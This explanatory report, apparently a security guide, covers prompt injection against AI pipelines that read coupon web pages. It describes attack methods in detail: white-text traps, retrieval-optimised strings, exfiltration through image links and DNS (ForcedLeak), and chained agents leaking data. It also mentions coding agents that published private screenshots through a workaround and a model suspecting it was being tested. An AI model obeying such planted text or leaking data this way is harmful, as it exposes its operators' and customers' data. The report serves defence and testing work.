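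Price isn't a reliable guide to a model's resistance, however. Claude Sonnet 5 sits below Opus 5 in Anthropic's range, but in the July browsing test 0.93% of attempts succeeded against Sonnet 5, compared with 3.70% against Opus 5. The stronger coding attacker had a success rate of 19.47% against Sonnet 5 and 90.93% against Opus 5. Sonnet 5 did worse on Gray Swan's benchmark in July, with a success rate of 5.9% within 15 attempts, compared with 2.0% for Opus 5. Training against injection seems to matter at least as much as size, and a company choosing a cheap model can look for one whose developer publishes results for that exact variant.

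Pipelines also tend to use plain text, which is short and so costs less to process. In the test by Khodayari and colleagues, attacks succeeded more often with plain text than with any other page format. A small model reading plain text combines the two conditions with the highest attack success rates.

### What a small rate adds up to

Suppose a pipeline reads 40 pages a day that contain hostile text, and the model obeys in 0.1% of cases. Both numbers are assumptions. Over a year the model reads 40 × 365 = 14,600 such pages, and the expected number of successes is

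14,600 × 0.001 = 14.6

or about 15 a year, roughly one every 25 days. The chance of a success on any single day is only 3.9%, so a team that watched the system for a week would probably see nothing.

| Chance that the model obeys | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.5 |
| 0.1% | 15 |
| 1% | 146 |
| 3.9% (all models in the web test, plain text) | 569 |
| 8% (small models in the web test, plain text) | 1,168 |

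A single bad source with a few dozen offer pages could supply all forty hostile pages a day, since the affected hosts in Common Crawl had 34 affected pages each on average. But only about one host in 87,000 carried an injection, so most lists of a few thousand sources would contain no such site by chance. For those lists, the yearly figure would be near zero until someone added such a site or an attacker targeted the company.

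Successes would also cluster. If the 40 pages share a template, wording that works on one will tend to work on others, and the pipeline may read the same pages again the next day. The average would still be 15 a year, but there might be none in a typical year and several hundred in a bad one. If separate model calls extract, translate and categorise each offer, and hostile text has a 0.1% chance of succeeding at each call, the average rises to about 44 a year. Some of these successes would be trivial, such as a silly word in a description, but they count the same as a false web address that shoppers click on.

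### Planting harmless traps

Published success rates were measured with other people's prompts, converters and tasks, so a company needs to test its own pipeline as a whole. Blueinfy ran such a test at ACME but published no numbers. The design used by Khodayari and colleagues is a good template for counting successful attacks. It includes many different injections and several formats, and a person checks each answer.

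The testers first set up coupon pages for invented merchants on a domain the company owns, and add the domain to the source list in the normal way. They shouldn't plant anything on other people's sites. Each page contains a realistic offer and one trap, which is an instruction with a harmless result. The traps should cover every kind of content the pipeline might read: visible text, white text, comments, metadata, structured data, alternative text, headers, PDFs, images and passages in other languages. Some traps can reuse common wording from the web, and others should be written for this pipeline's task, since a real attacker would also adapt the text.

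A good trap shows whether the model obeyed an instruction or only copied it. If the trap asks for a particular word in the description and the word appears, the model may have just copied the whole sentence. Asking for the sum of two numbers is better, because the sum appears nowhere on the page, so a description that contains it shows that the model acted on the text. The sum also survives translation into Polish and, if each page uses different numbers, identifies the trap. Typed fields such as category and discount have no room for a marker, so traps for those fields can ask for a wrong value instead. A matching set of pages without traps shows how often those values are wrong anyway.

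The testers then follow each page through the pipeline and save what exists after every stage, from the raw server response to the newsletter draft. The chance that an attack leaves a false record is a product of three parts:

P(false record) = P(text reaches the model) × P(model obeys, if it does) × P(record passes the checks, if the model obeys)

Separate counts matter because a change to one part can leave the total looking fine for the wrong reason. The results below are invented.

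| Carrier | Test pages | Text reached the model | Model obeyed | Record stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White text | 300 | 300 | 3 | 2 |
| Comment in the page's code | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lettering in an image | 300 | 180 | 0 | 0 |

The zero for comments doesn't measure the model's resistance, because the converter removed the comments before the model could see them. If a developer later switches to a converter that keeps comments, that protection disappears. The zero for images is based on 180 pages instead of 300, because OCR missed the rest. Runs that end in an error need a separate column, or readers will mistake them for successful defences.

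The pipeline should block test records at the last step before publication so that they don't reach customers. After the test, the testers delete every record from the test domain, including copies in search indexes and backups, because a trap left in the database is itself a stored injection.

Harmless traps probably overstate the risk of theft while giving a fair idea of the risk to records, because a model may be readier to add two numbers than to leak a password. Realistic test pages also matter, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic found Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than Anthropic's other recent models did.

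The test needs repeating after every change to the model, the prompt or the converter. Some changes come without notice, such as the apparent switch to text extraction that Liu and Ming found in Gemini's web chat. Running a small set of traps every week can catch such a switch, and the full test can wait for planned changes.

### How many test pages are enough

Zero successes don't prove a rate of zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

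*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If no attack succeeds in 300 trials, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 0.99%. A pipeline that fails on 1% of hostile pages would still get through a 300-page test without a failure about one time in twenty. At the upper bound, a pipeline that receives 14,600 hostile pages a year could have as many as 145 successful attacks.

| Independent trials without a success | True rate could still be as high as |
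|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

To support the 0.1% figure in the yearly example, a company would need about 3,000 trials with no successful attack. Writing that many different traps is harder than running the trials or checking the results. A pipeline built to read thousands of pages can process 3,000 in a day or so, and a simple program can check for a total in the description.

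The word "independent" therefore carries a lot of weight. Ten runs of one page are not ten separate pieces of evidence, because a model that ignores a trap once will usually ignore it again. Statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *m* is the number of runs per trap and *ρ* measures how similar those runs are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 30 traps, ten runs each and an assumed *ρ* of 0.5, the 300 runs are worth about 55 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 5%. The commissioned test that Heaton describes had 720 runs. Counted as independent, they give a bound of 0.4%, but as 72 separate scenarios they give 4.1%. Anthropic's 129 clean browsing scenarios give 2.3% by the same method.

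The estimate is also uncertain when some traps work. Three successes in 300 independent trials suggest a rate of 1%, with a 95% range from about 0.2% to 2.9%. This makes small differences between two models hard to detect. A company would need about 2,300 independent trials with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model had doubled the rate from 1% to 2%. A weekly run of 50 traps will show whether defences have failed badly, but not whether they are gradually weakening.

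These bounds apply only to attacks like those tested. Rehberger's success rate of at least 60% is far above even the cautious 4.1%, and more runs of the same 72 scenarios would only have lowered the bound further. A company learns more if someone who didn't build the pipeline spends a few days trying to get a false total into the database, and can see the published records and revise each failed attempt.

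## What damage can follow inside the organisation?

Suppose the false offer from Harlow Boots is in ACME's database, with a discount of 60 instead of the shop's actual 20. The record causes harm only when a program or person acts on it, and the harm depends on what that program or person can do. A pricing program that uses the number can lose ACME money, and a chatbot can repeat it to a customer. An internal assistant can mistake the description for an instruction, and it may have access to files and email that the collector never had.

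### From record to decision

One false record can matter even among many honest ones. Suppose 20 honest footwear offers have an average discount of 15% and a maximum of 20%. Adding the false one raises the average to 17.1% and barely moves the median, but it raises the maximum to 60%. Many uses of a coupon database depend on the maximum or minimum. For example, a newsletter features the biggest discounts, and a price-matching program looks for the lowest competing price.

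Suppose ACME and Harlow Boots both list the same boots at £100, and ACME's program matches the lowest competing price after coupons. ACME would charge £80 using the correct coupon record, but the false one makes it charge £40. If 500 pairs sell before anyone notices, ACME has given away 500 × (£80 − £40) = £20,000 more than it meant to. A customer who wanted cheap boots could have planted the false record.

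A publisher in an affiliate network earns commission when a shopper reaches a store through its tracked link, so an attacker who controls the link in a record collects the commission. If 2,000 shoppers click the link in a day, 3% of them spend £80 each, and the commission is 5%, the attacker earns 60 × £4 = £240 that day. The shoppers get what they ordered at the normal price, so they have no reason to complain.

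A false expiry date is even harder to notice, because nobody misses an offer that has disappeared from a list. After the ACME exercise, Blueinfy warned that a trap could influence business processes long before anyone noticed. In all these examples, the loss grows every day.

### Who pays when a customer believes it

A Canadian case shows that a company can owe a customer money for a discount its software misdescribed. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it also linked to a page on the same website that ruled this out. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused the refund.

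In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated a chatbot's misleading answer as negligent misrepresentation. To win such a claim, a customer must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot's answer. Customers didn't have to check one part of the site against another. Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

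The decision carries little weight as a precedent because it comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, whose rulings don't bind the courts. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list on private law, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, described it as an incremental development, since the law already dealt with liability for pre-programmed automated tools. Air Canada also relied on contract terms without giving the tribunal a copy, so a company that gave the tribunal clear terms might do better.

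False coupons differ from Moffatt's case in ways that mostly favour the company. Air Canada was describing its own fare to its own customer, and Rivers based the duty of care on that relationship. A coupon website repeats other shops' offers, often to visitors who pay it nothing. A shopper who enters WALK20 also sees the real price before paying, so will rarely be able to show a loss. Moffatt had to pay the full fare first and claim the discount afterwards. Customers also pay first with cashback, rebates and price-match promises, so a false record of one of these is more likely to lead to a successful claim.

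The tribunal in Moffatt's case asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care to be accurate. It didn't consider false information planted by an outsider, because nobody had planted any. A company that publishes whatever thousands of unknown websites claim, without checking it, would probably struggle to show reasonable care too.

### A second reader with more access

The sentence in white letters on the coupon site was a request to any AI reader for praise and a web address. The extraction model that read it had no tools, so at worst the sentence spoiled one record. But ACME's marketing staff might also use an assistant that can search the coupon database, look up sales figures and customer details, and send email. If the sentence is still in the description field, that assistant will read it too. The attacker, who has no access to this more powerful system, has then reached it through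 a database that the staff regard as their own.

A test on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to handle support requests, shows how access can spread further. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* describes how Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni wrote an instruction in a support ticket, asking any AI agent to email him sensitive data from someone else's ticket. The agent that read the ticket had a harmless job, such as sorting requests into categories, but it called on other agents that could read customer records and send email, and those agents carried out the instruction. ServiceNow replied that the system was working as designed. It updated its documentation and warned customers, but left the feature on by default.

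Costello's result means that an agent's own permissions aren't enough to judge how dangerous it is. An agent with no access to customer data can still be dangerous if it can send requests to another agent that has that access.

### Will anyone retrieve the planted text?

A database can hold millions of records, but a model's context window can hold only a small part of them. For each question, software therefore selects a few records to put in the prompt, a step called retrieval. A stored injection has no effect unless the software selects it.

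Software often selects records from a coupon database with an ordinary query. When a marketer asks for the ten best footwear offers, the software filters by category and sorts by discount. If an attacker has entered 70 in the discount field and chosen the right category, the attacker's offer will appear near the top, and the query will return its description along with the discount. A false value in a typed field can therefore deliver an instruction written in a free-text field.

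Other systems search by meaning. A program called an embedding model converts each record into a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, a vector, so that texts about similar things have vectors that point in similar directions. It converts the user's question in the same way. The software then compares the question's vector *u* with each record's vector *v* by their cosine similarity,

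sim(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

which is 1 when the two point in exactly the same direction. It passes the records with the highest scores, often the top five, to the model.

Earlier tests of prompt injection mostly assumed that the model would read the attack text. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested this assumption on 11 public document collections that researchers use to compare search methods, ranging from about 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. They added a single hostile document for each of 100 ordinary questions per collection and checked whether it appeared in the top five search results. A plain attack text never appeared in the top five in any collection.

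They then put a short string of words in front of the attack text to raise its similarity to the question. Their program started with 5,000 random strings of ten tokens, scored each with the embedding model and kept the best fifth. It built the next 5,000 mostly from tokens that were common in the strings it had kept, and repeated this for 30 rounds. This took up to 150,000 requests to the embedding model, which cost $0.21 with one of OpenAI's models. On seven of the collections, five to ten tokens were enough for the hostile document to appear in the top five nearly every time. On two that the researchers singled out as harder, strings of about 15 tokens typically worked more than 80% of the time.

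The content of the collection affected whether attacks succeeded, but its size made no visible difference. On one of the harder collections, the fifth-best honest document had an average similarity to the question of 0.75 where the attack succeeded and up to 0.82 where it failed. An attack text has to rank above honest documents, so it works best on subjects the database covers poorly.

Chang and colleagues also tested what planted text could lead an AI agent to do. They gave the agent a former Enron employee's mailbox, taken from a public archive of the bankrupt energy company's emails, and added one hostile email for each of ten frequently asked questions. The table shows how often the agent did what the attacker wanted when the email began with both the optimised string and the user's question.

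| Result the attacker wanted | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gives the attacker's answer | 16% | 4% |
| The agent adds a phishing link to an email it sends | 84% | 74% |
| The agent emails a phishing link to every contact | 98% | 84% |
| A single agent runs code that steals login keys | 2% | 22% |
| A team of agents runs code that steals login keys | 80% | 36% |

GPT-4o almost never ran the hostile code when it worked alone. In a team, the agent that ran the code saw only a request from another agent, not the email it came from or the user's original question. The researchers suggest that the agent therefore treated the code as harmless. Costello found the same weakness in ServiceNow.

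These percentages are poor predictions for a system built today. Both models are old, the test used only ten questions, and the attacker knew each question in advance. The optimised strings also depend on the embedding model. Strings made with one small open model put the hostile text in the top five only 10% of the time when the target used an OpenAI model. The researchers didn't test systems that combine this search with keyword matching or use a second model to reorder the results, and they say either could weaken the attack.

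The finding that plain text is never retrieved is less reassuring for a coupon company than it seems, because the plain text in that test had nothing to do with the questions. A hostile coupon for walking boots would be relevant to a question about walking boots. In the mailbox test, copying the user's question into the email was enough to get it into the top five every time in four of the five tasks. A hostile coupon may face strong competition from hundreds of honest footwear offers, but an attacker can submit many coupons, while the researchers limited themselves to one document per question.

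### Output that turns into code

Damage can occur even when the model makes no mistake, if a programmer puts the text of a record into a web page or database command as though it came from a trusted source.

Suppose a coupon's description contains a short script, and the company's website inserts descriptions directly into its pages. Every visitor's browser then runs the script with the same rights as the site's own code, so the attacker can read what visitors type or send them to another shop. This long-known flaw is called cross-site scripting. Web developers prevent it by escaping the text, which means replacing characters such as angle brackets with codes that the browser displays but doesn't act on.

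A content pipeline can undo the escaping that keeps posted scripts harmless. When a visitor posts a script on a legitimate forum, the forum replaces characters such as < with codes, so browsers display the script as text instead of running it. The pipeline's conversion step turns those codes back into ordinary characters so that the model reads what a person would see. If the model copies the script into the description, the record then contains a working script that was inert on the original page. The company's website has to escape it again before displaying it.

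Database commands have the same problem. Parameterised queries prevent it by keeping values separate from commands, but a programmer may not bother with them for text that comes from the company's own model. Ordinary data often exposes the fault before an attack does. An apostrophe ends a text value in SQL, so the first offer from a shop with an apostrophe in its name can make the command fail. If the team fixes only that shop's name, other text can still alter the command.

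Typed fields are much safer than free text, since a whole number from 0 to 100, for example, can't contain a script. Parameterised queries don't help, however, when a model writes the command, as in assistants that turn a manager's question into SQL. The hostile text then influences the command through the model, and the damage is limited to what the assistant's database account can read or change.

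Attackers can also combine old flaws with new ones. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack that researchers at the security company Varonis built against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an organisation's emails and files. The attack used a web link to put text into the assistant's prompt, along with two classic web security bugs, one of which was a timing-dependent way to insert HTML. After a single click by the victim, it could steal emails, meeting details, private files and codes used to confirm a login.

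### Three conditions for a leak

In 2025 the software developer Simon Willison described a combination he called the "lethal trifecta". An attacker can use prompt injection to steal data from an AI system if the system has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and has an outbound channel (a way to send data out, such as an email, a web request or a link to an image). Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, even if the model follows every instruction it finds. The table shows which of these conditions each stage of the coupon pipeline meets in a typical design.

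| Stage | Does a model read outside text? | Private data within reach | Outbound channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discover | Only if a model chooses the sources | Logins for affiliate accounts | Web requests |
| Fetch | No | Logins and cookies | Web requests |
| Convert to text | Only if a model reads the images | None | None |
| Extract | Yes | Whatever is in the prompt | The record, if the company publishes it |
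| Translate and categorise | Yes | Whatever is in the prompt | The record, if the company publishes it |
| Store | No | The whole database | None |
| Use, by an internal assistant | Yes, through stored records | Sales figures, customer details, emails | Email, web requests, image links |

The internal assistant meets all three conditions even if it never opens a web page, so a company that reviews only the programs that connect to the internet would overlook it.

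Attackers can extract secrets even from a model without tools if the company publishes its output. Suppose a developer puts confidential commission rates in the prompt to help the model choose between offers. The owner of a coupon page could add text telling the model to include those rates in the description, then read them on the company's website the next morning. Keeping secrets out of the prompt prevents this.

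Fetching is safe in the table only because an ordinary program does it. If a developer replaces the separate steps with one browsing agent logged in to the company's affiliate accounts, that agent reads hostile pages, holds private data and can open any web address.

The three conditions concern theft, but an agent that can change prices, delete records or send a newsletter can also do damage without revealing anything. Sewani's collection of ten hostile web pages included an attempt to make coding assistants delete files. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, Sewani ranks the danger by what the AI can do, calling one that can only summarise low-risk and one that can send email, run commands or make payments a high-impact target.

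### ForcedLeak

The closest documented parallel to a poisoned coupon record is ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce. Companies use Salesforce's software to store information about customers and sales, and Agentforce lets AI agents work with those records. Noma Security found the flaw it exploited and reported it to Salesforce on 28 July 2025. The forum user Nytro (2025) reproduced Noma's account in *ForcedLeak*.

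The attack began with Web-to-Lead, a feature that lets a company put a contact form on its public website. Anyone can fill in the form, and the answers go straight into the customer database as a "lead", or possible buyer. Noma looked for a field with room for instructions. The name, company and email fields accepted only 40 or 80 characters, but the description field accepted 42,000.

Noma's testers had already asked the agent what colour red and yellow make. It answered, so they knew it would handle requests unrelated to sales. They then submitted a lead whose description contained a list of requests, including one for the email addresses of the company's other leads. The last request was for the agent to end its reply with an image whose web address contained those email addresses.

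The text sat in the database until an employee asked the agent about that lead. The agent looked up the addresses and produced the image link, which contained them. A browser has to send an image's full URL to request it, so the server received the addresses without the employee clicking on anything.

Salesforce's defence against this step was a content security policy, a list of the domains from which a browser may load images on its pages. One domain on the list, my-salesforce-cms.com, had expired. Noma bought it for $5 and set up a server there to record incoming requests. The browser treated the address as one of Salesforce's own. The list also allowed any address under Amazon's main cloud domain, where anyone can rent storage, so the expired domain may not have been the only way to send data out.

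Noma's demonstration is less impressive because the employee asked the agent to check the lead, answer that person's questions and draft an email with the results. This told the agent to answer any questions in the description, so the attacker only had to put harmful ones there. Employees do make such requests, but the test doesn't show what the agent would have done if someone had asked it for a summary instead.

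Salesforce recovered the domain and restricted where its agents could send data. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that from 8 September 2025, administrators had to list every outside domain their agents needed or risk disruption to their service. The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025) quotes the company's notice, which describes the list as protection against data escaping "after a successful prompt injection". The fix removed the outbound channel but did not make the model any harder to confuse. Salesforce called prompt injection "a complex and evolving area" in a statement to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. Willison, in *ForcedLeak*, called the flaw a classic case of the lethal trifecta.

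*Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Zenity Labs got around the fix about a year later, again using the Web-to-Lead form to make an agent disclose company names and deal sizes. This time the data left through the domain name system (DNS), the directory computers use to find the server behind a web address. Whoever owns a domain can run the server that answers lookups for names within it. If an agent's reply contains an address with stolen data in the name, the lookup can send that data to the domain's owner even if the page never loads. This method got past Salesforce's check on untrusted links. Zenity reported the problem in June 2026, and Salesforce completed the fix on 18 August.

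A company that relies on blocking the outbound channel therefore has to find every route out, including ones that nobody thinks of as sending a message. In the coupon pipeline, the equivalent of the form is a website that accepts submitted offers, and the equivalent of the 42,000-character description is a free-text field with no limit. Noma dismissed the 40-character fields as too short to be useful.

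### Demonstrations and real losses

Researchers have kept finding leaks of this type. In April, *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (Security Boulevard, 2026) reported another flaw involving Agentforce's public forms, and one in Microsoft's Copilot that began with a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system. In both cases, the agent could email customer data out. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 3 December 2026) described three ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot through emails, without the victim clicking anything. The title refers to EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on the same product.

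All of these attacks are demonstrations by security researchers, most of whom work for companies that sell protection against them. They prove that the attacks were possible but don't show that criminals used them, a distinction that is easily lost as the reports spread. For example, *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, covers the April flaws. An automatically generated note classes the event as direct harm because someone exploited the flaws in practice, but the same entry credits their discovery to a security company, Capsule Security. Counting such entries as thefts will overstate the number of victims.

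The number of reported victims could also be too low. In ForcedLeak, the only outward sign was a browser's request for an image from an approved domain. A company that didn't keep records of such requests would have no evidence of the attack afterwards.

AI agents can expose internal data without an attacker or a prompt injection. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* describes a 2026 exposure in which coding agents published pictures of unreleased software, client information and financial data. Developers attach screenshots to proposed code changes so that colleagues can review them. GitHub's website allows this, but the command-line tool that agents use had no such feature for private projects, so the agents uploaded the pictures to public projects and linked to them. In one case, the agents saved the workaround as a standard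 procedure, and many of them eventually used it for every development ticket.

Access to private data and an outbound channel was enough for these agents to cause a leak. They would have passed Willison's test because they read no hostile content. An assistant that writes ACME's newsletter could make the same kind of mistake with a customer list, even if none of the coupons in its database were malicious. The security company Glow, which found the screenshots, reported that 93% of cases involved projects under a developer's own username rather than the company's account.

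## Which designs limit what page text can control?

Training makes a model less likely to follow instructions in a web page, but can't guarantee that it never will. A developer can instead design the pipeline so that little harm results if it does. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once a model has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action that damages the system or its surroundings. This rule also covers the model's output, because a link in an answer can leak data and a sentence in a record can mislead the next model.

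Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can reliably meet this rule with current language models. They describe six patterns that come closer to meeting it, each of which limits what the agent can do. These limits hinder a coupon pipeline less than a personal assistant, because the pipeline does the same few things with every page.

### A reader without tools

The simplest design uses a quarantined model, which has no tools, no secrets and no control over the program's next step. An ordinary program downloads a coupon page, converts it to text and starts a new model call containing the developer's prompt, the schema and the page. The model returns a record, and the program checks its form, adds the source's address and the time, and saves it. Even if the model follows every instruction an attacker put on the page, the direct result is only a bad record, because the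 model can't reach the database or choose the next page to open.

A schema limits what an attacker's text can put in the model's output only if the model's provider enforces it. Snyk's *Building Safer AI Agents with Structured Outputs* warns that the text can override a schema that is only part of the prompt. A developer can check this in the request to the provider, where the schema should have its own field.

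An enforced schema can still admit injected instructions. Snyk, which sells security tools, claims that they fail because they don't fit the structure, but the category field in its own example, a program that classifies customer feedback, accepts any string, so an attacker's sentence would fit.

### One call for each page

If a developer sends twenty pages in one call to save money, text on one page could change the records from the other nineteen. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend a separate call for each document, a pattern they name after map-reduce, an older method of splitting a large computation among many machines. In the "map" step, an isolated model reads one document and returns a restricted answer. In the "reduce" step, an ordinary program combines the answers. A second model can combine them instead if software first ensures that the answers can't contain instructions.

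One example is a tool that screens job applications. If a single model reads all the CVs together, one applicant can hide an instruction to ignore everyone who has worked for a certain company. If a separate call scores each CV, the applicant can still inflate their own score, much as they could by inventing experience, but can't lower anyone else's.

In the coupon pipeline, a separate model call for each page prevents a hostile site from altering the Harlow Boots record taken from another site, but the hostile site can still publish a false Harlow Boots offer of its own. Separate calls per page also do not protect contributors to the same page from one another. Where a site's layout marks off each offer, a program can first split the page into pieces and send each piece to the model in its own call, which keeps a visitor's comment out of the call that reads the shop's offer.

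### Assistants that have to act

ACME's marketing staff might want an assistant that searches the database, writes newsletters and sends email, so it needs some tools. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe several ways to restrict such an agent. The most restrictive is the *action selector*, which turns a user's request into one of a fixed set of actions and never receives the results.

*Plan-then-execute* is a looser design in which the agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything from outside. If a marketer asks it to send today's best offers to a manager, the plan is to read the database and then send the manager one email. Malicious text in a coupon can't add a second email or change the recipient, but it can alter what the email says. *Context minimisation* removes the user's request from the model's input once software has turned it into a database query. It mainly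 protects against hostile users, such as a customer who asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to offer a huge discount.

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, but never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads outside text. An ordinary program called the controller passes work between them. Suppose a marketer asks for an emailed summary of the latest Harlow Boots offer:

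1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the offer and store it as VAR1.
2. The controller fetches it and reports only that VAR1 now exists.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1.
4. The controller gives the offer to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2.
5. The privileged model asks the controller to email VAR2 to the marketer, and the controller inserts the text as it sends the message.

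The privileged model has planned the whole job without reading the offer. Willison allowed one exception, in which the quarantined model picks from a fixed list of categories and the controller checks that the answer is on the list. But Willison called the solution "pretty bad". It makes the software more complicated and the assistant less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model undoes the protection.

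### CaMeL: tracking where each value came from

Researchers at Google DeepMind found a gap in the two-model design. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. The quarantined model reads the notes to find the address, but hostile text in the notes could make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant would then send the document to the attacker while still following the plan the privileged model wrote.

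DeepMind's remedy was CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), which Willison (2025) describes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program line by line and calls the quarantined model wherever the plan needs a fact from outside text.

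The interpreter also tags every value with its origin and who may read it. A value derived from another inherits that value's tags, so Bob's address carries a tag showing that it came from the notes. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against human-written rules. A rule for email might allow messages to known addresses and require the user's approval for any other.

CaMeL's developers acknowledge that it doesn't fully solve prompt injection. Somebody has to write and maintain the rules, and people who must approve many actions tend to start approving everything. In the outside test by Choi and colleagues, CaMeL's normal mode let through nearly a quarter of data injections. Its strict mode stopped them all but completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as an undefended agent.

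### FIDES: labels on all data

Microsoft's FIDES also keeps outside text away from the planning model, but the planner chooses one step at a time instead of writing the whole program first. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built it on a decades-old method for tracking how data moves through software. Each piece of data has an integrity label, which is trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read it. When the system combines *x* and *y* into *z*, it also combines their labels:

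label(*z*) = label(*x*) ⊔ label(*y*)

For integrity, T ⊔ U = U, so one untrusted input makes the result untrusted. For confidentiality, only people on both inputs' reader lists may read the result. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read *x*, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read *y*, then only Ben and Cara may read *z*, which is derived from both.

Rules based on these labels determine which tool calls can go ahead. An action with consequences, such as a payment, can go ahead only if the decision to take it was based on trusted data. A message can carry information only to people allowed to read it. FIDES hides a tool's result in a variable only if showing it would change the planner's label, so the planner can still see the trusted parts.

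The planner can get information about a hidden email by sending a quarantined model a query with a narrow answer, such as whether the email requests a meeting. FIDES ranks answers by how much information they can hold, from yes-or-no values to choices from a list to free text. A rule can then accept an untrusted yes or no but reject an untrusted sentence. The planner can also open the email directly, but the planner's label then becomes untrusted and the rules block any payment.

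Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks that Choi and colleagues also used. They counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its rules switched off, and none with the rules on. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks each agent completed when not under attack. The last column gives the share of tasks in which the right next step depends on what the outside data contains.

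| Task area | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, with rules | FIDES, with rules | Next step depends on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Workplace messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

The last column explains much of the loss in banking and messaging. Write *S*(*d*) for the set of action sequences that complete a task when the outside data is *d*. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works whatever the data contains:

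⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅, taken over all possible *d*

A task is data-independent if the content the agent reads doesn't affect which actions it takes, as when it summarises three emails and sends the summary to a colleague. Adding a meeting to the calendar only if one of the emails requests it is data-dependent. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules forbid. The poor travel result instead came from GPT-4o often mishandling the variables. With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

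A coupon pipeline is data-independent because it fetches, extracts and stores in the same order whatever a page contains, so it should lose far less than a banking assistant.

The finding of zero successful attacks is weaker evidence for a coupon company. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that some attack in the benchmark used, but a company has to label its data without knowing where attacks will appear. They also did not count attacks that changed some text without changing what the agent did or leaking anything, though in a coupon database changed text is often all the damage an attack does.

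### Successors in 2026

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that defences like CaMeL and FIDES reduce task completion by up to 30% across all of AgentDojo. The researchers, several of whom developed FIDES, consider the comparison with an undefended agent unfair because real products ask a person to approve risky actions, while the undefended agent in a benchmark acts freely. They therefore measure how many approvals an agent needs to finish its tasks.

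The agent PRUDENTIA adds to FIDES a planner that tries to avoid breaking the rules. The agent can also ask a person to vouch for a document, which it then treats as trusted. If a harmless email that the system labels untrusted lists ten jobs, the person can vouch for the email once instead of giving ten separate approvals. PRUDENTIA completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES without human help, and reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. On a second benchmark, which had only data-independent tasks, it needed no approvals. But the researchers who built PRUDENTIA counted approvals on harmless tasks and assumed that the person always agreed, so the results don't show whether people would notice hidden text in a document before vouching for it.

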